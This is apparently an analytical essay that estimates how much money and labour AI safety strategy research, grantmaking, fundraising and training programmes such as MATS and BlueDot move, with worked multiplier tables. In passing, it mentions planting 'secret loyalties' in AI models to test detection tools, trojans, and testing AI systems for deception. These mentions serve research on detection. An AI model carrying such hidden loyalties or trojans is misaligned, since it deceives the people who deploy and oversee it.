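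The forum post's author distrusts very high multipliers at groups that raise money mainly from effective altruists, who might well have given effectively without being asked. One for the World mostly reaches people outside that group. If 80% of what it raises is additional, it moves about $2.80 per dollar. A group with a gross multiplier of 10 would move only $2.50 per dollar if a quarter of its donations were additional.

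Funders of these groups expect similar returns. Basnak (2025), in *Reflecting on Our Recent Effective Giving RFP*, describes $1.57 million of grants from Coefficient Giving (a large philanthropic funder, then called Open Philanthropy) and its partners to 11 fundraising organisations, the strongest of 40 applicants. Basnak forecast that these 11 would raise about $4.30 of adjusted donations per dollar, but also found that the applicants estimated their own impact in very different ways.

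If these groups turn one dollar into several, it is puzzling that large donors haven't already funded them fully. A commenter on the forum post suggested that the marginal multiplier might be 1 or less even where the average is 6. The post's author replied that Coefficient Giving has a fixed budget for these groups and doesn't keep funding them until the marginal multiplier falls to 1, and that rich people may feel awkward about paying someone to fundraise for them. The commenter's and the author's explanations are both plausible, and an average multiplier can't distinguish between them.

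GiveWell resembles a strategy research group more closely, because its donors follow its research. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million to the opportunities it had found. Both totals are gross figures that don't subtract the good the money would have done elsewhere. There were also deep cuts to foreign aid in 2025, which may have moved some donors to give more regardless of GiveWell's research.

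### When decision-makers only cite the research

The evidence becomes much weaker when the money doesn't pass through the organisation that claims to have influenced it. The Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank, commissions leading economists to compare ways of spending money across many causes. Grace reported that aid donors had cited its research in spending decisions worth at least $5 billion. The Center's budget at the time was between $1 million and $2 million a year, so the gross multiplier would be in the thousands if measured against one year's budget, or in the hundreds if measured against a decade's.

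Grace's main example was a $4 billion investment in nutrition by the British government, but a UK government press release shows that the money was pledged by all the donors at a 2013 summit in London. They pledged $4.15 billion for spending up to 2020, part of which depended on matched funding. Britain's additional commitment was £655 million (about $1 billion), including £280 million of matched funding. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Impact* page describes the $4.15 billion as pledges "quoting" its research, which is accurate but is little evidence that the research caused them.

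The donors had other evidence. Scaling Up Nutrition's *A Historic Moment for Nutrition* (2013) notes that the medical journal *The Lancet* launched a series of papers on nutrition just before the summit, and calls it the strongest evidence to date for urgent action. Governments may also have decided to spend the money for other reasons and then looked for research to justify it. A citation shows that somebody in the government knew of the research and found it useful to mention, but not that the money would have gone elsewhere without it. Grace acknowledged that good evidence on this would be hard to get.

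The Center may still have been well worth its budget. If its research shifted 1% of the $5 billion to uses that were 10% better, the gain would be $5 million, or several years of its costs. The citations are also consistent with a shift of 0.1%, which would gain $500,000, less than one year of its costs.

The Pew-MacArthur Results First Initiative, a joint project of two American foundations, had a more direct way to affect spending. It helped state governments compare the costs and benefits of their own programmes. Grace reported the initiative's claim that six states had redirected $38 million to more effective programmes. The original wording, in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Achieving Success With the Pew-MacArthur Results First Initiative* (2014), is "shifting, cutting, or allocating" that sum. Cuts don't redirect money, and allocations may be new money, so the amount that moved from a worse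 programme to a better one could be much smaller.

Two years later, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew and MacArthur Foundation Renew Partnership for Results First* (2016) reported that participating states had directed $152.1 million to evidence-based programmes since 2010, with an estimated return of $521.3 million, or about $3.40 per dollar. The foundations had committed a little over $12 million before that year's renewal, for a gross multiplier of about 12, though this ignores the time of state officials. The gain from redirecting the money would be the full $521 million if the states' old programmes returned nothing, but about $65 million if they returned $3 per dollar. To know how much of this the initiative caused, you would have to compare these states' budgets with those of similar states that didn't take part.

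It is still more believable that Results First changed decisions than that a citation did, because the states had agreed to use its model. *Managing toward Evidence*, an academic review, concluded that the initiative appeared to have some success in making policy decisions better informed. But Grace mentions a study by the initiative which found that, although every American state had done some cost-benefit analysis between 2008 and 2011, only 36 had used the results in policy decisions.

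### Applying this to AI strategy research

There is no comparable count of the money moved by AI strategy research. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that effective giving organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, about 30% of it to reducing global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI. Moore couldn't get 2025 figures from some of the relevant funds, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Even complete figures would show only where the money went, and a strategy researcher would also need to know which arguments led donors to send it there.

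Judging by the fundraising figures, a successful organisation might expect a multiplier of perhaps 3 to 10 after corrections, rather than hundreds. Strategy research could easily do worse, because it often moves money that was already going to AI safety. Suppose a research group had the same costs as Giving What We Can in 2023–2024 and influenced the same $27.5 million, but only by moving it to projects 25% better than the old ones. The gain would be $6.9 million. Subtracting the staff's forgone donations would leave $2.9 million, a multiplier of about 0.7 on what the group had spent. Even the 25% would be a guess. Charity evaluators can tell Giving What We Can which charities are highly effective, but Moore lists no impact-focused evaluator for AI risks apart from Founders Pledge.

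By Whitfield's figures, only about $5,000 of a pledge's $15,000 value comes from the pledger's first five years. Someone who expects the important decisions about AI to be made within five years should therefore value new pledges at about a third of the published estimate. Strategy research that changes a large grant this year avoids this delay. It can also reach far more money through far fewer people. Moore estimates that Coefficient Giving alone moved about $1 billion in 2025, roughly half of it to reduce catastrophic risks. But Whitfield's surveys gave the least evidence of influence among the largest donors, so a researcher who hopes to have changed a very large grant needs better evidence than the grant's size.

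## How does research change where AI safety money goes?

A few dozen people choose most of the AI safety projects that philanthropists pay for. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended these grants. He spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Still, the group is small enough that a strategy researcher who wants to redirect this money could meet them in person.

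Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, it gave the field over $400 million in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, also expected about $1 billion of AI grants. However, Coefficient's hiring announcement includes work on catastrophic biological risks in its $1 billion, so the AI figure may be lower.

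### From a question to a payment

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who had spent years writing research reports at Open Philanthropy, took over its grants for technical AI safety. She wanted early warning of how soon AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, would become really effective, but the existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) were too easy and unrealistic to provide it.

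She then designed a programme to fill it. Open Philanthropy published a request for proposals that described what a good benchmark for agents would look like and gave good and not-so-good examples. The application form asked for details that would show how informative each proposed benchmark would be. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this led to $25 million in grants, and that a broader call for evidence about AI's effects on the world led to another $2–3 million.

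Research shaped this programme from the start but also slowed it. Cotra acknowledged that a sceptic could say she should have put in far less effort and funded twice as much across ten areas. If the extra money would otherwise have stayed in the bank, her grants had to do twice as much good per dollar to justify the slower approach. She was pretty happy with the benchmarks but said her wider attempt at this kind of grantmaking was "not a wild success".

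When nobody applies to fill a gap, a grantmaker has to find a founder. Muehlhauser, for example, wanted people to start a credible scorecard of AI companies and to develop technology for verifying compliance with AI agreements. Finding the right person can take months. One grantmaker travelled abroad and persuaded a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation.

Sometimes a project already has a potential founder who only needs encouragement. Hazell noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety, and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start one to teach practical policy skills. The institute had already considered this, but it went ahead because of his advice and a grant from Coefficient. Hazell can't claim credit for the idea, but he can for the fellowship starting when it did, and perhaps for it starting at all.

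The grantmaker must then convince the person who approves the grant, usually a senior colleague or the donor, who knows less about the subject and has less time. Grantmakers in AI safety seldom rely on a full cost-effectiveness calculation at this stage. According to 80,000 Hours, they mostly combine rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. The grantmaker can use a strategy paper to explain clearly why the problem matters, and the approver can check or dispute that explanation.

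Many grants are made with much less research than this. Cotra said that most of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants between 2015 and 2022 depended on whether the applicant seemed to be a good researcher who cared about safety. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its foundation left hundreds of people without grants it had promised them. Cotra made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks, which was too little time to study each applicant's research agenda. Research seems to have influenced which problems got a funding programme more than which applicants got the money.

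### How Open Philanthropy came to prioritise AI

The best-documented change in Open Philanthropy's priorities came in 2016, when it made AI risk a major priority. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it was placing a larger bet on AI that year than on its other focus areas. He also published the forecast behind the decision, which gave at least a 10% chance that the next 20 years would bring "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) said that without this belief AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

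Karnofsky based the belief less on formal research than on long technical discussions with three friends who worked on AI, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, though he warned that they were not a representative sample. Muehlhauser had reviewed surveys of AI experts and attempts to extrapolate trends, such as when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain, but Karnofsky found that this gave him "relatively little to go on". The survey he considered most useful asked experts by what year there would be a 10% chance of human-level AI. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that people had answered off the cuff.

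Holden Karnofsky first heard the argument about AI risk in 2007 and assumed that the relevant experts had good reasons not to worry. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he changed his view after getting to know AI researchers, seeing how people received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so no body of experts had studied the problem and dismissed it. He called his change from sceptic to advocate a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund this work. Strategy research helped redirect a great deal of money, but it took nine years and worked partly through other people's reactions to it.

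Open Philanthropy then did its own research on timelines, meaning forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. The best-known example is Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using comparisons that ranged from the computation one human brain does in a lifetime to that done by all of evolution. Her median estimates ran from about 10^28 to about 10^41 operations. She assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years while developers became able to afford more computation, and worked out when they could afford enough. Her median date was 2050.

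Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that the report changed grants for the worse. He believed that Open Philanthropy's decisions rested on the assumption that AI was about 30 years away and had less than a 10% chance of causing utter ruin. He recalled its staff saying that views like Cotra's would determine his institute's chances of funding, and he asked insiders to prove him wrong.

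In reply to Yudkowsky's post, several people said that the median date had little effect on the money. Karnofsky wrote that from 2016 to 2022 he spent significant time considering what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained, and that a 10–50% chance of human-level AI by 2036 seemed like plenty of reason to act urgently. Another respondent thought that most AI safety money went to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios than the ones Yudkowsky described, partly because staff thought the earlier ones were easier to influence. A researcher at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded remembered asking an Open Philanthropy staff member for an opinion and getting no answer, because the funder didn't want grantees to copy its beliefs.

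The insiders' account is fairly convincing, and it implies that Cotra's report had only a small effect on grants. If a funder is already preparing for AI to arrive early, moving the median forecast from 2060 to 2050 changes little. The decision depends on whether the chance of early arrival is big enough to act on, and Karnofsky had already decided in 2016 that it was. But the insiders were defending their own decisions, and Yudkowsky worried partly that researchers would say what funders wanted to hear, which a funder would find hard to detect.

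The effect on other researchers is clearer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, says he went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the inputs he thought were wrong and got a median forecast of around 2030. He says his later forecasts build on hers, although another commenter doubts this.

Open Philanthropy also paid outsiders to challenge its views. Its *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) announced $225,000 in prizes for new considerations that could influence its thinking on timelines and risk. Yudkowsky complained that all the money went to arguments that AI would arrive later and pose less risk. A reader commented on Open Philanthropy's post about the winners to ask how it had updated its views. A funder could come close to measuring what research changes by publishing its probabilities and planned grants before and after such a contest.

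### What is one more grantmaker worth?

Muehlhauser wrote in 2026 that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving's announcement is a little more modest, with an average of at least $10 million a year per grantmaker and more than $50 million in the first year for many. At $320,000 per person-year, $30 million pays for about 94 person-years of work, so the gross multiplier is about 94 if the only cost counted is the grantmaker's own year of work.

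The net multiplier is much smaller. Some of the grants would have happened anyway, because a colleague would have approved them. For the other grants, Muehlhauser said that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually sits in an account for another year, so a new grantmaker gets credit only for the money arriving a year sooner. The grants may also be less valuable per person-year than the direct work the grantmaker could have done. Nobody has measured any of these corrections, so the figures below are only illustrations.

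| | Sceptical | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-years funded | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Share that colleagues would not have funded that year | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Value lost if the money waits a year | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Quality compared with the grantmaker's own direct work | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Net multiplier | 1.2 | 6.6 | 70 |

The loss from waiting matters most, and it can be the whole value of a grant if the founders give up. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, described giving seed funding to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and had other job offers. She said the grant probably would not have happened with less staff time. But an established charity may lose very little by waiting, and the money can earn a return in the meantime.

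A project's quality is also hard to judge. 80,000 Hours warns that some projects are still looking for money because other funders rejected them for good reasons. A new grantmaker who doesn't know those reasons may mistake a bad project for a neglected one.

Using Coefficient's average of $10 million instead of $30 million lowers the middle estimate from 6.6 to 2.2. That is still better than direct work, but far below 94. Sharing the credit with the donor and the founders would lower the estimate further.

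A strategy researcher can influence more money than a single grantmaker can, but must first persuade somebody. Suppose a year of research could make $1 billion of grants 1% better, which is worth $10 million, or 31 person-years. If the research has a 10% chance of success, and there is a 50% chance that the funder would have made the same change anyway, the net multiplier would be about 1.6. A 1% improvement is ambitious, since it is equivalent to making $40 million of grants 25% better.

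All the estimates of how much money grantmakers move come from people who were recruiting for the job. Muehlhauser gave his in an appeal for applicants. Hazell was urging people to consider the career, and was about to join another funder, the Astralis Foundation. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and used to employ the guide's author. These people know the work far better than outsiders do, and Coefficient has acted as if it is short of staff. It closed a call for proposals on AI governance partly to free up its grantmakers, and extended a hiring deadline because too few people had applied. This is good evidence that Coefficient wants more grantmakers, but we can learn little from it about how much good the next $30 million would do.

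### If money is plentiful, why do good projects lack it?

The blogger Scott Alexander found the shortage of grantmakers puzzling. Replying to Muehlhauser's appeal, he named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He asked why the money shouldn't go to them if it was just sitting in an account.

Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which temporarily hires people who know the field, sometimes including him. They investigate for a month or two, then move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and underfunded. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it does more harm than good, the fund should stop. He couldn't see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient was begging for grantmakers and those groups still needed money.

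Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but gave several reasons why one that Coefficient likes might still want money:

- It may be looking for other funders so that it depends less on Coefficient.
- It could do some good with the money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It may have found a use for more money only after its last grant, and Coefficient can't reassess every group every few months.
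- It may be waiting for Coefficient to investigate a renewal or an expansion.

He added that Alexander's information might also be out of date if a group had just received a large grant. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser expected most of the new staff time to be spent developing strategy and creating organisations, which takes far longer than answering applications.

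Muehlhauser's reply explains how both shortages can exist at once, but also weakens the case for the largest multipliers. Topping up a grant to a good, familiar organisation takes little work. If Coefficient could do that with the $30 million, the new grantmaker adds only the difference in value between the new projects and the top-ups. If the new projects are 25% better, the 94 person-years shrink to about 23 before any other correction. If Coefficient instead holds the money because the top-ups don't meet its standard, it must expect to find something better later, so the delay can't be losing all of the money's value.

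Alexander's suggestion has limits too, because five grants of $10 million come to $50 million, or about 5% of what Coefficient expected to give in 2026. Quick top-ups could absorb that much, but someone would still have to find uses for the other $950 million.

### The grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy agreed to give $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy mainly hoped to influence how OpenAI approached safety. OpenAI is now one of the companies leading the race to build more powerful AI, and some people who care about safety regard the grant as a serious mistake. One of them, replying to Muehlhauser's appeal, said Coefficient should publicly examine what went wrong instead of just trying to hire more talented people.

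The money itself probably made little difference to OpenAI. Karnofsky noted in 2016 that its funders had committed $1 billion, so the grant was about 3% of that amount. The grant was much larger relative to the rest of the field. It averaged $10 million a year, while donors gave only about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. The clearest loss is therefore the work independent safety researchers could have done with the money, if there were enough of them to use it.

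The grant's influence on OpenAI is harder to judge, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved without it. If the board seat made OpenAI more careful, the grant may have been worth far more than it cost. If Open Philanthropy's support mostly helped OpenAI look responsible and recruit people who cared about safety, the grant may have done harm far beyond its size.

It seems worth working out why Open Philanthropy made the grant, because the reason affects which research could prevent a similar mistake. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted this, since the explanation could be long timelines, short timelines or Sam Altman's skill at persuasion, and none of these would teach us much. But if a bad forecast caused the mistake, better forecasting could prevent the next one. If the funder overestimated what a board seat can achieve, it needs research on how companies make decisions rather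 than better timelines.

### Anthropic's public offering

Much larger sums may soon be available. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is more than a hundred times what Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026.

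Most of this money is neither certain nor available yet. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and that the founders haven't decided when they will give, how much or to whom. The founders can't sell some of their shares for up to a year, and many employees can't sell or donate most of theirs until spring 2027. When they donate, the money may go into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity. The totals also depend on the share price, and a 10% fall would reduce the founders' pledge by about $11 billion.

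Two other sources of money come with the offering. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Independent safety groups may receive little from that fund. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic plans to keep its AI safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving, possibly including help for workers affected by AI. The fund's shares also can't pay for lobbying or political donations.

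Even a small share of the new money would be more than today's grantmakers could handle. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If 3% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion more a year. If each grantmaker handled $20 million a year, the field would need another 55 grantmakers, roughly as many as Hazell thought existed.

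The new donors are also busy and mostly inexperienced. David Callahan, editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, said in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that the very rich often give little at first, partly because they have no time to work out what to do with the money. Some of the best recipients may refuse their money. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and says it is much stricter than that in practice. Critics quoted by Transformer (which also gets most of its funding from Coefficient) worry that Anthropic's staff will mostly support groups that share their worldview, including groups meant to hold Anthropic to account.

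A larger budget is harder to spend well, but it also makes good advice more valuable. Suppose an adviser helps a donor with $10 million do 20% more good, which is worth $2 million. A donor with $1 billion will soon run out of outstanding projects, so their average grant will be worse, and perhaps the adviser can improve their giving by only 5%. That is still worth $50 million, or 25 times as much.

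This calculation assumes that the donor follows the advice and that there are people to hire. If $30 million only raises the salaries of people who already work on safety, it doesn't buy 94 extra person-years. In that case, an adviser who helps new people start useful work may be worth more than one who picks the best existing groups.

### Paying for results

Besides hiring grantmakers, a funder who wants to spend more money could offer to pay anyone who achieves a particular result. With a prize like this, the funder has to judge results instead of predicting which applicants will produce them. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed spacecraft to space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams together spent more than $100 million, and one won in 2004.

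That is a gross multiplier of at least 10, but it measures what the teams spent, not what they achieved. Some of the money probably paid for work the teams would have done anyway, and some for unsuccessful designs. Prizes can also fail completely. Google's prize for landing a private spacecraft on the Moon expired without a winner, although in such cases the funder keeps the prize money.

Another method is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one. AI safety funders could similarly promise to buy AI inspection tools or secure computing facilities from any company that met the specification.

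The case for these methods is strongest when money is growing faster than the number of people who can spend it well. A $100 million prize doesn't need ten times as much investigation as a $10 million one. Prizes can also attract people no grantmaker has met, which matters in a field where funders rely heavily on personal networks. But entrants have to pay their own costs until they win, so prizes suit companies and rich institutions better than researchers who need a salary while they work.

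The main difficulty is describing the result in advance. For example, Forethought wants researchers to study secret loyalties in AI models. A funder could hire one team to plant such loyalties in a set of models, and offer $20 million for a tool that finds 95% of them with few false alarms. The test would be cheap to run and its results hard to dispute, but the winning tool might detect only the kind of loyalty that the first team knew how to plant. Someone would first have to do strategy research to work out which kinds a real conspirator would use and how the test should represent them. If that research is wrong, every team competing for the prize will spend its time on the wrong problem.

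## How does it change who works on AI safety, and on what?

Someone who spends a year persuading an equally able graduate to take up AI safety seems to add a whole career of work, or about 40 years, compared with the one year they would add by doing safety research themselves. Matt Putz made this argument in a forum comment and invited people to attack it. By this estimate, a recruiter breaks even with a 1 in 40 chance of recruiting one person in a year. Putz thought the true break-even chance might be nearer 1 in 10, which still seemed very doable to him.

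Recruiters take much of what they say from strategy research, because the case for changing career rests on claims about what AI will do and what would help. So if the 40 to 1 estimate is even roughly right, some of the credit belongs to the people who worked out those arguments.

### From 40 years to half a year

Counting 40 years of work for each recruit substantially overstates the effect of recruiting, because most recruits don't stay that long, their work arrives late, and some would have come anyway. The example below assumes that 10% of recruits leave the field each year, that a recruit needs two years of training before starting, and that research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay. The 20% rate comes from *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), a model built for the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The other inputs are guesses.

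| Correction | Value of one recruit, in person-years |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| 10% leave each year | 9.9 |
| Work starts in two years and loses 20% of its value a year | 2.3 |
| Only one in three would not have come anyway | 0.8 |
| Their other work would have been 30% as valuable | 0.5 |

A recruiter therefore needs to recruit about two people a year to match a year of direct work. Without the 20% discount, a recruit would be worth 2.3 years rather than 0.5. But someone who rejects the discount and expects AI to take over research in five years gets a similar estimate, because the recruit then has only three working years, worth about 0.6 after the other corrections.

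A good programme can reach the threshold of two people a year. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has taught more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work in the field full-time. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* assumes that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, which amounts to nearly 100 careers. If BlueDot has averaged seven staff since 2021, it has added about three careers per year of staff time. At 1.6 years per career (2.3, less the value of their other work), the net multiplier is about 4.6. If the courses made people only 2% more likely to join, the multiplier is 0.9.

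The 10% is an assumption, and the 1,000 seems high given that 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at "over a thousand" people in 2025. Either a very large share of the field has taken a BlueDot course, or the two counts use different definitions. If most of the field has taken the course, many of them were presumably already entering the field when they took it.

The best evidence that recruiting changes careers comes from a funder, Coefficient Giving. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing.

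This shows that the programmes reach the people who end up in the field. It is weaker evidence that those people would otherwise have done something else, and Bergal acknowledges some of the reasons. The team found respondents partly through the organisations it was evaluating, and respondents may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking. The survey also couldn't reach people whom a bad introduction had put off the field.

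A survey would count two people as successes even if the effects on their careers differed greatly in size. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal about nearly accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Nanda took a year of AI safety internships instead, after learning from a call with 80,000 Hours that it was fine to explore the field without being certain about it. The call seems to have changed most of a career. Catherine Brewer, the Coefficient grantmaker, thought that knowing people in Oxford who cared about AI safety had sped things up by perhaps six months.

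### When recruits attract more recruits

The table treats a recruit as one worker, but recruits also bring in their friends. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, tried to account for this. If a movement of 10,000 people gains ten a day and will eventually level off at 100,000, ten extra recruits bring its whole growth curve forward by one day. Each of the 90,000 people still to come then joins a day earlier, which adds 90,000 days of work. That is about 250 years, or 25 years for each extra recruit.

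A recruit's value depends almost entirely on how large the movement will get. If it levels off at 20,000 people, a recruit is worth 2.5 years, and if it reaches 10 million, 2,500 years. It also matters when the gain arrives. If the movement grew by a steady ten people a day, it would take 25 years to level off, and the gain would be spread evenly over that time. Someone who cares only about the next five years would therefore count a fifth of it.

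Cotton-Barratt also assumes that a movement grows mainly because its members recruit others, which is doubtful for AI safety. The field grew from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, and 80,000 Hours attributes part of that growth to the surge of interest in language models. If most people join because of news about AI, an extra member today has little effect on the field's future growth.

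Careless recruiting can also lose a movement more members than it gains. In another of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a movement heading for a million members can recruit 300 people at once, but in a way so controversial that it puts off 1% of everyone who might ever join. Recruiting the 300 brings growth forward by a month, but the movement eventually has 10,000 fewer members. Over the twenty years after it levels off, the loss is more than twice the gain. In a foreword added in 2017, Cotton-Barratt noted that large movements are also harder to coordinate, and that for some problems the ideal community might be quite small.

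Direct work attracts people too. Cotton-Barratt thought that a shortage of credible work was holding back interest in existential risk, whereas donors to global poverty could already see charities that worked. Doing useful research, or setting an agenda for it, might therefore be one of the best ways to recruit. This makes direct work a stronger alternative to full-time recruiting. If a year of visible safety research also draws in one person, it is worth about 1.5 years of research, and a recruiter would have to bring in nearly three people a year to match it. The effect is probably weaker now that safety papers appear regularly at the main machine learning conferences, but it hasn't gone away. Academics who supervise students, for example, recruit while doing research.

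### How much of MATS's record did MATS cause?

MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder first gave $250,000 in 2019 to what was then a side project of some students connected with Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. (The letter's author is married to a MATS research manager.)

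The 80% covers people who finished before 2025, according to Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS. A 2024 survey by MATS found a similar share, 78%, but more than a third of those were researching independently rather than in a job. Only 46% of alumni answered, and if none of the rest were working in the field, the true share would be 36%.

Even if the 80% figure were reliable, it would only describe where people went. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) proposes that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part.

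MATS's surveys give mixed evidence, mostly on the first part of the test. Among alumni who answered in 2024, 78% said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though "possibly" could mean very little. But 30% said they would have come without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way in. Asked in a later survey what had helped, 32 of 123 respondents credited research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. A stronger CV can simply move one applicant ahead of another. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound.

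Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly aims to get the strongest people into safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't claim that they would all have gone elsewhere. This matters because bringing a good researcher in a year early adds about a year of that researcher's work, but we can't tell from the 80% figure how often this happens.

Suppose that 80 people in a MATS cohort of 100 enter the field, and that a quarter of them, or 20, would not have done so otherwise. If someone equally good would have taken half of those 20 jobs, MATS has added ten people. They can start at once, so with the same attrition and discount rates as before, they add about 36 person-years of work. MATS has a few dozen staff. If 30 of them run two cohorts a year, each cohort takes 15 person-years of staff time. MATS then adds about 2.4 person-years for each one its staff spend, not counting stipends,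 mentors' time or what the fellows would otherwise have done.

This leaves out the organisations that alumni have founded, which may account for most of the value. Marius Hobbhahn, who started Apollo Research to test AI systems for deception, says it would not exist without MATS. By MATS's count, 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. Apollo alone could be worth more than all the ordinary placements from Hobbhahn's cohort. The effects can also be negative, and in the 2024 survey two alumni of the first four cohorts were helping to train Anthropic's models.

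It is harder to say whether someone else would have filled the jobs. 80,000 Hours reports that the best candidate for a safety job is often much better than the second-best. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that employers were extremely selective and that AI was raising the bar for newcomers. But two training organisations estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 people for research in 2026 and only 300 for all other kinds of work. With so many junior researchers competing for jobs, an additional one is likely to take a job that someone else would have filled.

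A better estimate would be easy to get. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, of whom about 120 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. MATS (2026) found that application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated earlier fellows, so applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an offer are probably similar. Thomas-Walters suggests comparing their careers 18 months later. A commenter who works with another programme objected that their programme exists mainly for the best three of its 15 participants, whom this comparison would miss. Thomas-Walters replied that the best people are also the most likely to succeed without a programme. Both points are fair, but the comparison would still be far better than asking alumni.

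### The Center for AI Safety's model

The Center for AI Safety's model puts all these corrections into one calculation. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year. This is a year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. For each participant, the model multiplies the following inputs and adds up the results over 60 years:

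- hours of research
- type of researcher
- ability
- relevance of the topic
- productivity at that stage of a career
- chance of still being in AI research
- the 20% discount for each year of delay

The benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 to support ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and, if they do, would work for 58 years, so each is expected to produce 1.16 years of research. Without the programme, they would have worked on irrelevant topics. The programme therefore adds 11.6 years of research in total, or 58 years per million dollars. Realistic inputs for productivity, staying in the field and delay reduce the estimates for real programmes by a factor of 20 to 70.

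The model's benchmark is paying an outstanding scientist $500,000 to spend a year studying trojans (hidden behaviours planted in an AI system). This yields 170 research years per million dollars. Dividing each programme's result by 170 gives something close to a net multiplier.

| Programme | Research years per $1 million | Compared with funding the scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Stipends for undergraduate researchers | 340 | 2.0 |
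| Student group at a top university | 140 | 0.8 |
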